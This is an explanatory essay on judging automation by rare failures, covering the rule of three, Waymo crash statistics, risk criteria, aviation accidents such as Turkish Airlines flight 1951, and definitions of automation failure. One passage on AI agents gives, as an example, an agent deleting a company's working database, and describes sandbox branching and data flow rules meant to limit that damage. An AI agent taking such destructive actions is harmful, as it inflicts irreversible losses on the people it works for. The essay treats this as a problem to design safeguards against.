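Evaluations of automation usually report averages, such as the mean time per task or the share of correct results. A short test may not contain any failures. Even if it does contain one, the average may barely change, and a longer test does not solve this problem.

### Tests without failures

In the earlier comparison, full automation gains 10 units per use and fails once in 1,000 uses. People fail to recover from 60% of its failures, at a cost of 10,000 units each, so its true value is 4 units per use. A designer who tries it 1,000 times has a 37% chance of seeing no failure at all. These are the possible results, assuming that a failure costs nothing if somebody corrects it:

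| Unrecovered failures in 1,000 uses | Chance | Measured value per use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 10 |
| 1 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | −10 |
| 3 or more | 2% | −20 or worse |

No test of this length can give the correct value of 4, and more than half give 10. A test with no failures gives the same result however much a failure would have cost. If each unrecovered failure cost 25,000 units, full automation would lose 5 units per use on average and the diagnostic aid would lose 1. Full automation would still score 10 in 55% of tests, and the aid can never score more than 4, so the designer would choose wrongly more than half the time.

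*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch (1995), explains to surgeons how much they can infer from a record with no adverse events. If an event has probability p on each use, the chance of n uses without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of approximately 3/n. By this "rule of three", after n uses without an event, one can be 95% confident that its probability is no higher than 3/n. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

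For full automation, the designer needs about 5,000 uses without an unrecovered failure to exclude a rate above 0.0006. After only 1,000 such uses, the rate could be as high as 0.003 and the true value as low as −20 units per use. If one unrecovered failure occurs during the test, the designer needs about 7,900 uses to exclude a rate above 0.0006. The rule assumes that the risk is the same on every use, so strictly the count should start again after a software update that might change the risk.

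The rule of three gives an upper limit, which is usually much higher than the best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule puts its risk at no more than 1.8%, 12 times the known risk of the old agent. They instead start with a prior (a probability distribution for the risk before seeing the data) based on the old agent. Including the data from the 167 patients then lowers the estimated risk from 0.15% to 0.022%.

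Suppose a designer expects full automation to have an unrecovered failure rate of 0.0006, because a similar system did, and gives that expectation as much weight as 1,000 uses. After 1,000 uses without such a failure, the estimated rate is 0.0003 and the estimated value is 7. If the designer gives the expectation only as much weight as 100 uses, the estimated value rises to about 9.5. Trusting the old system's record less makes the new system look better, because the failure-free test counts for more.

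Using the upper limit as a precaution can backfire by making a danger look smaller, as Winkler and colleagues show. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the rule of three's upper limit for the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% with their best estimate of that rate. The same thing could happen to an operator deciding whether to believe an alarm that has never sounded before.

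### Averages that barely move

Suppose that a run of the robotic arm takes ten minutes, but in one run out of 1,000 the arm hits a table after two minutes and the run ends there. The collision costs 10,000 units:

| Measure over 1,000 runs | No collision | One collision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per run | 10 minutes | 9.992 minutes |
| Runs completed correctly | 100% | 99.9% |
| Net value per run | 10 | 0 |

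The collision cancels the benefit of the automation, yet it changes accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point and slightly improves the mean time. A diagnostic aid that left five harmless errors in 1,000 runs would rank lower, at 99.5% accuracy, than automation that had wrecked the arm.

Something similar may be true of head-up displays, which project flight information onto the pilot's view through the window. Wickens and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis which found that these displays helped with most tasks but made pilots worse at noticing very rare events. In their own pooled data, pilots with a head-up display missed 36% of unexpected events outside the window, compared with 27% for pilots without one. An average over ordinary flights would include the benefits but almost none of the misses. The evidence is weaker for complete surprises. Pilots with the display missed fewer of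 those, but the difference was not significant, and some of the pilots without it were using the distracting highway display.

Averages from experiments can also overstate the cost of failure. In the robotic-arm experiment by Li and colleagues, one of the seven trials contained a failure, so an average over all seven would weight failures as if they happened on 14% of runs. Reporting routine performance and failure performance separately is better because each designer can then weight them by the failure rate expected in service.

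### One first failure per person

Experimenters can stage a failure instead of waiting 1,000 uses for one, but they can surprise each participant only once. Pooling studies does not always provide enough first failures either. In Wickens and colleagues' review of unexpected events, only one study, with eight pilots, provided data on departures, and its miss rate was 50%. If each pilot met one event, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. Even if 20 people all recover from their first failure, as many as 14% of people in general might not.

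A researcher could get more data by staging several failures per person, but the results would mix first failures with later ones, which people miss less often. In the review, the miss rates for events outside the window were 50% for complete surprises and 23% for later events. At those rates, 20 pilots who each meet five events would have an average miss rate of about 28%, because only 20 of the 100 observations would be first failures.

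The right mixture of first and later failures depends on how the automation will be used. If every operator uses it 1,000 times, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure each time, 37% of operators never see a failure, and 63% of all failures are an operator's first. The miss rate in service would then be about 40%. It would be closer to 50% if operators changed jobs often, because more of the failures would be an operator's first.

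Staged failures are still useful because they reduce how much ordinary use a designer must log. With ordinary use alone, a designer would need about 157,000 uses of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the true difference of 2 units between full automation and the aid. If the designer knows that both designs fail equally often, about 50,000 logged uses in total and 400 participants, each facing one staged failure, would give the same chance.

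### The record of driverless cars

If the worst outcome is rare enough, even hundreds of millions of uses may be too few. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The figures for deaths use the national rate in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which is only a rough guide to driving on city streets:

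| Outcome | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | About 182 | About 1,023 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 3 | About 58 |
| Death | Not reported separately | 0.011 to 0.014 | Not reported separately | 3 or 4 deaths |

The evidence on injuries is strong. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The second figure is based on only 64 crashes, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the result was 4% worse than for human drivers. IIHS could not calculate rates for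 other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

Three serious-injury crashes instead of 58 is a large improvement. Allowing for chance, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. But the count is small enough for a few classification decisions to matter. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot get the police report in time.

For deaths, Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistical test. Even if nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would exclude only death rates above 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the rate for human drivers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reports that a RAND Corporation analysis put the requirement at 275 million miles without a death. Under the 2019 paper's own method, someone who is already 90% confident that the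 cars are 100 times safer than people needs only 69 million miles, but someone who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

The large fall in injuries makes it plausible that deaths have fallen too, but a rise in deaths alone would barely change the injury rate. If a new version of the software raised fatal crashes from one to two per 100 million miles, injury crashes would rise only from 67 to 68. Waymo also combines the miles driven by all its software and hardware versions, because separating them would leave less data for each. A problem with the latest version could be hard to see in the total.

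Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation is a sensible way to study events this rare, but the original crashes all involved human drivers, so the simulations cannot show whether driverless cars will cause fatal crashes that people would not. None of these figures apply to cars that need a driver to take over. For those cars, IIHS warns that drivers may tire from monitoring the system and trust it too much.

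### Expected value or the worst outcomes?

Suppose a designer does know the failure rates. Expected value multiplies the full cost of an unrecovered failure by its probability. Some people would want to give disasters more weight than that, and three other criteria do so in different ways.

As with detectors, a designer can use a worst-case rule, here applied to the worst single outcome, or a cap, here applied to the probability of disaster. The average of the worst outcomes (known in finance as expected shortfall) takes a fixed share of uses, such as the worst 0.1%, and averages their cost. Applied to the example, with a cap of one unrecovered failure in 2,000 uses, they give these results:

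| Criterion | Full automation | Diagnostic aid | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value per use | 4 | 2 | Full automation |
| Worst single outcome | −9,990 | −9,996 | Full automation |
| Probability of an unrecovered failure | 1 in 1,667 | 1 in 5,000 | Aid |
| Average failure cost in the worst 0.1% of uses | 6,000 | 2,000 | Aid |

The ranking in the last row is the reverse of the ranking by expected value. Each design fails once in 1,000 uses, so the worst 0.1% of uses are the failures. With full automation, 60% of failures cost 10,000 units and the rest cost nothing, for an average of 6,000. With the aid, only 20% cost 10,000.

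The worst-case rule again ignores probability. Both designs can cause the same disaster, so the rule selects full automation for its small routine gain, even though full automation causes the disaster three times as often. A cap takes probability into account, but a slightly different cap can change the choice. If the cap were one in 1,000, both designs would meet it, and full automation would be chosen because its expected value is higher.

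The average of the worst outcomes depends less on the exact cutoff. The aid does better than full automation whether the designer averages the worst 0.1%, 1% or even half of all uses. But this criterion gives almost no weight to everyday benefits. Full automation would have to gain about 4,000 units on every use, instead of 10, to do better than the aid in the worst 0.1%, and few people would turn down a benefit that large.

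The best argument for using expected value is that losses average out over many uses. An organisation that uses full automation a million times can expect to gain about 4 million units, give or take half a million, compared with about 2 million with the aid. Choosing the aid because its worst outcomes are less severe would almost certainly leave the organisation poorer.

That argument fails if one disaster would end the operation. Over 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one unrecovered failure is 45% with full automation and 18% with the aid. A small firm that could not survive a loss of 10,000 units would have good reason to choose the aid. A supporter of expected value can reply that the firm has underestimated its loss, because going out of business also means losing all future gains. If the true loss is above 15,000 units, the aid also has the higher expected value.

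This reply is mostly right, and it usefully puts the disagreement into one number that people can argue about. It works less well when the people who could be harmed get little or none of the benefit. For example, a pedestrian gains little from a passenger's cheaper taxi ride. A legal limit on the probability of a fatal crash protects the pedestrian however large the passengers' total savings are.

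None of these criteria makes up for missing data. The average of the worst outcomes depends on the same unrecovered share as the expected value, so if that share could be anywhere from 16% to 84%, the 6,000 in the table could be from 1,600 to 8,400. Winkler and colleagues advise using candid probabilities rather than conservative ones. A cautious designer can follow this advice by using the best estimates with a cautious criterion. Entering the rule of three's upper limit and then looking only at the worst outcomes would count the same caution twice.

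### Limiting the damage

Another approach is to make the worst outcome less bad. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by changing files, databases and other systems. It starts from the equation value = benefits − costs. The benefits build up gradually over many successful tasks, while a failure does its damage suddenly and may be hard to reverse, as when an agent deletes a company's working database.

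Ang and colleagues conclude that people judge agents by their worst case instead of their expected performance, and that better average reliability will not persuade them while a catastrophe remains plausible. They cite earlier research showing that one conspicuous failure reduces trust and that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. That research gives reason to expect some reluctance, but the claim that reliability makes no difference is too strong. A catastrophe that happens once in a billion tasks is still plausible, and many organisations would accept that risk.

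Their proposal has two parts. One is branching, which gives the agent an isolated copy of the system to work in. The agent can try several approaches there and keep only the result that works. The copy has to include everything the task depends on. If it includes the agent's program but not its database, changes made during an experiment will leak into the real data.

Data flow control sets rules for how information may move and checks them automatically. For example, an agent that prepares tax returns might be allowed to enter an expense only if it comes from a real receipt, and to deduct no more than half the cost of a meal. The database enforces these rules as it runs each query, so they do not depend on the agent's judgment. In tests on five database systems, enforcement added almost no running time. Ang and colleagues also had two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, check queries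 against a simple rule instead of the database. The models scored only 0.4 out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

Branching is further from being ready. None of the five database systems the researchers tested could complete their benchmark. In a search that needed 1,000 steps, one system finished 3% of them and another 17%. The researchers' own prototype for copying a whole working environment takes about 1.5 seconds to save one gigabyte of memory and files, compared with nearly nine for existing tools.

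In the expected-value formula, these measures mainly reduce the cost of an unrecovered failure, which also makes short tests much more informative. Suppose they limit the cost in the earlier example to 1,000 units instead of 10,000. After 1,000 uses without an unrecovered failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.003 by the rule of three, but the expected loss would be at most 3 units per use instead of 30. Full automation would then be worth at least 7 units per use, while the aid is worth at most 4, so the designer could choose full automation with reasonable confidence.

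Branching limits the damage from an agent's mistake only if somebody notices it before the agent's changes are copied back to the real system. A reviewer who approves a bad result can still let the full damage through. An agent also cannot take back a sent email or a filed tax return. Ang and colleagues suggest that outside services should offer versions of these actions that can be undone, or that agents should practise on simulations of those services. Data flow rules can block some of these actions in advance, but only those that somebody thought to prohibit.

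## Can an unforeseen failure be given a probability and a cost?

The expected-value rule adds up losses only from failures that somebody has listed, so it leaves out any other failure, however much damage it would do. In the earlier comparison, full automation was worth 4 units per use and the diagnostic aid 2. Suppose full automation can also fail in a way that nobody has thought of, once in 10 million uses, losing 30 million units each time. That would lower its value by 3 units per use, to 1, and make the aid the better choice, but the analyst would have no way of knowing.

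Designers add alarms, backups and procedures for the failures they expect, so the failures that still cause disasters will tend to be the ones they missed. Leaving these failures out of a model probably also favours the more automated design, because a machine that does more has more parts and rules that can interact unexpectedly. Engineers often list possible failures using failure modes and effects analysis, in which they work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Skraaning and Jamieson point out that this method covers only "known unknowns" and is typically applied to one failure at a time.

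### Two kinds of black swan

Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) popularised the term "black swan" for an event that nothing in past experience suggests is possible, that has an extreme impact, and that people find easy to explain afterwards. Wickens borrows the term but requires only that the user of the automation does not expect the event, though the analyst may know about it. A failure that researchers stage in an experiment is a black swan only in this weaker sense, because they planned it.

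In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, apparently because the crew had selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists two similar A320 events. In 1988, an A320 in the wrong descent mode almost landed three miles short of Gatwick. In 1990, a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the crew caught the error. The mistake may have been a black swan to the Strasbourg crew, but an analyst who had read the earlier reports could have listed it and roughly estimated its frequency. The objection to the models concerns failures without such precedents.

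### What counts as an automation failure?

Researchers also disagree about which events to count as failures. Sebok and Wickens use a broad definition that covers faulty hardware and software, behaviour that surprises the user, and use in conditions the designers did not plan for.

Wickens and colleagues defined automation failure more narrowly in their reply about the nuclear control-room study, where a relief valve stuck open. They regarded this as a failure of the plant, because the automation under study was a computerised procedure system, which kept working. That system would have failed if it had disappeared, suggested wrong steps or not reported a critical state of the plant. Yet Wickens's 2021 slides give a stuck hydraulic valve as an example of an automation failure. The two positions are compatible if the hydraulic valve is part of the automation and the relief valve is not, but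 then the number of automation failures depends on what the analyst includes in the automation.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by Skraaning and Jamieson, criticises both approaches. A narrow definition leaves out accidents in which working automation acts on bad data. A broad one can end up including every bad outcome, so that researchers no longer know what they are comparing. The paper proposes a taxonomy of mechanisms, meaning recognisable patterns in the way that components, software and people work badly together. It has three main categories:

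- Elementary automation failures are isolated losses of function, for example when the automation loses power.
- Systemic automation failures arise from the way the automation depends on other parts of the system. A faulty sensor may feed it wrong data, or it may compensate for a broken component and so hide the fault.
- Human-automation interaction breakdowns come from a poor match between the design and its users, as when the automation enters a mode that the operator cannot see.

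A separate group covers human and organisational slips, such as switching off an autopilot by accident.

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, shows why the definition matters. One of the Boeing 737's two radio altimeters wrongly gave the aircraft's height as −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, therefore cut the engines to idle, as it is meant to do just before touchdown. The aircraft lost speed and stalled, and nine people died. The captain was an instructor with close to 11,000 hours on the 737, according to a human-factors report on the crash (Dekker, 2023).

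On a strict reading, the autothrottle did not fail, because it responded correctly to the height it was given. Suppose an invented record of one million approaches contains one crash like this. The autothrottle itself broke twice, it acted on wrong data eight times (including the crash), and it surprised the crew 40 times while working as designed:

| Events that count as failures | Failures per million approaches | Crashes | Share not recovered |
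|---|---|---|---|
| The autothrottle breaks | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| It breaks or acts on wrong data | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| It breaks, acts on wrong data or surprises the crew | 50 | 1 | 2% |

The estimated probability of failure varies by a factor of 25 across the three definitions. The narrowest excludes the crash. The other two give the same expected number of crashes, because the broadest adds only failures that crews recovered from. An analyst can therefore use either, but must take the failure rate and the recovery rate from the same set of events. Combining the 10% in the middle row with the 50 failures in the last row would predict five crashes per million approaches instead of one, and combining it with the two failures in the first row would predict 0.2.

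The taxonomy does not remove this problem. Skraaning and Jamieson classify flight 1951 as both a systemic failure and an interaction breakdown, so adding the rates for the categories would count it twice.

### What the commentaries add

The journal published 15 commentaries on the taxonomy. Several commentators, including Roth, who examined the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident, pointed to failures caused by designers' lack of foresight. Skraaning and Jamieson agree that they should have included this mechanism from the start. Their omission supports the worry that such lists are incomplete, because even two specialists who set out to list the ways automation fails missed an important one.

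Kanaan and Donmez used the taxonomy to classify 93 automation failures from experiments on road vehicles. Of these, 82 involved unexpected or hidden modes and only two were systemic. If other fields are similar, the available recovery rates provide very little evidence about accidents like flight 1951. None of the commentators argued that the failures used in experiments are representative of those in real work.

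It is unclear how much this matters for predicting recovery. Skraaning and Jamieson accept a critic's point that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the categories, and they are now studying responses to systemic failures in nuclear control rooms. Van Paassen (2024) argues that operators mainly care about what the automation does, and see any loss of support or wrong behaviour as a failure. If the cause makes little difference to them, a recovery rate from one kind of failure may apply to another that looks the same. This would not justify applying a rate from obvious breakdowns to hidden faults, which look different to the operator.

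In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw would rather have human factors specialists work on how displays show what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed. Skraaning and Jamieson consider this too reactive because it starts from accidents that have already happened. Still, a display that clearly shows falling speed could help with many causes of low speed, including some nobody has listed.

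### What accident records can and cannot supply

Gawron's list contains 26 aircraft accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013. One of the commentaries classifies 15 of them (58%) as involving operators who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. It finds confusion about the automation in 27% and difficulty interacting with it in 36%, with some events in more than one group. This is good evidence that professional crews, not just students in laboratories, can lose track of what their automation is doing.

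However, the 58% is not the probability that a crew loses awareness when automation fails, because the list consists of examples of human factors problems and leaves out the failures that crews handled without trouble. The list also doesn't include the number of flights, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Gawron quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration review of voluntary reports that found incorrect settings in 28% of reports but a lack of mode awareness in only 6%. The reviewers suggested that the second figure might be low because people find it difficult to report something they were not aware of. Probabilities estimated from such reports would probably be too low for the failures that are hardest to notice.

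### Can experiments predict performance in complex systems?

Jamieson and Skraaning would object even if the list of failures were complete, because they doubt that anyone can use experimental data to deduce how people will perform a task in a reasonably complex system. They quote Price, who wrote in 1985 that the necessary data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". They also share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable.

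The control-room study gives some support to this view, even without its disputed null results. The crews repeatedly faced a stuck relief valve, a problem they could solve by closing a second valve. Some discovered this, some tried less productive approaches, and some never solved it. How quickly they acted also depended on what had triggered the emergency and what else they had to deal with. If licensed crews vary this much with a recurring fault, an average from students doing one or two tasks is a weak basis for predicting how such crews will perform.

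Sheridan, who helped devise the expected-value rule, also has doubts, saying in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective". Sheridan expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

The modellers reply that designers need predictions for situations nobody has experienced yet, which is why Sebok and colleagues built S-PRINT. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others can make it more useful for design. Jamieson and Skraaning say that David Kaber defends such models as handy and the best human factors researchers can currently offer. They answer that the lack of a replacement is no reason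 to keep a model that predicts badly.

That answer is fair, but their own approach has a similar limit. They prefer to build prototypes, test them in realistic work settings and draw design principles from the results. This should give better estimates for experienced operators and may reveal problems that nobody expected. But someone has to write the test scenarios, which will leave out any failure that no one has thought of. Designers also have to choose which prototype to build, and for that a rough prediction may be better than an unstated guess, as long as nobody treats it as a measured rate.

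### Reasoning without a known probability

A behavioural model such as N-SEEV avoids part of the problem because it predicts the operator's response to a failure without requiring the failure's probability. It may not require the cause either. Anything that sends the robotic arm towards a table, whether wrong coordinates or an unforeseen bug, will be visible in the view of the gap between them. A designer can therefore test whether the operator would notice the arm going off course, and apply the result to unforeseen causes.

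This stops working if the failure has no visible sign or an unfamiliar one. In one of Gawron's cases, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine in 1985, and the autopilot hid the approaching loss of control by compensating until it reached its limits. A model that assumed a visible warning when the engine failed would have been far too optimistic. Deciding how much to automate also takes more than the predicted response.

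To make the choice, a designer can turn the question round and ask how likely an unlisted failure would have to be to change the decision. Full automation leads the aid by 2 units per use. If only full automation can suffer the failure, and nobody can recover from it, the aid becomes the better choice once the probability times the cost exceeds 2. By the rule of three, a failure-free record would have to be this long to exclude such a probability:

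| Cost of the unlisted failure | Probability at which the designs tie | Failure-free uses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million units | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| 100 million units | 1 in 50 million | 150 million |
| 10 billion units | 1 in 5 billion | 15 billion |

The first row may be useful, because a widely used system can reach 1.5 million uses and engineers may have some basis for judging a probability of 1 in 500,000. In the last row, the designer knows the break-even point exactly but cannot tell which side of it the system is on. The method also needs a cost for the failure. For a robotic arm, the value of everything within reach may set an upper limit, at least if no lives are at stake. For software that controls many systems at once, there may be no obvious limit.

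If the same failure could affect both designs, and the earlier recovery rates of 40% for full automation and 80% for the aid still apply, its probability times its cost would have to exceed 5 to change the choice. A designer therefore needs to consider what could go wrong with the aid as well, because counting unforeseen failures only against full automation will always favour the less automated design.

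A designer can also replace the single probability with a range. Suppose a failure that can occur only with full automation would cost 1 million units and has a probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million. Full automation is then worth between 3 and 3.9 units per use, which is better than the aid throughout the range. If the probability could be as high as 1 in 100,000, the value could fall to −6, and the designer could no longer choose from the range alone. They would have to gather more evidence, limit the possible damage or decide how cautious to be.

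Choosing the ends of the range is the hard part. Past surprises can help if the new system resembles older ones. If similar systems had 20 serious failures and their designers had listed 12 of them in advance, an analyst who expects three listed failures per million uses of the new system could add two for unlisted ones. This is better than adding zero, but it assumes that designers still miss the same share of failures. It also doesn't indicate whether the next surprise will cost far more than the earlier ones.

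Some safety measures are worth considering even if nobody can estimate the probability of the failure they guard against. After flight 1951, the manufacturer in effect advised crews to mistrust the machine, watch it more closely and intervene earlier. Dekker criticises this advice, which left it possible for a single failure to lead to an accident. Comparing the two altimeters' readings before cutting the power could prevent that, whatever caused one of them to go wrong.

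Such a fix can introduce failures of its own, though. Van Paassen (2021) describes how a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, van Paassen's later commentary emphasises that the original and updated designs both rely on layers of separate rules, and that the update added more conditions. Each extra condition may prevent a known accident, but designers must also work out how it interacts with all the others.
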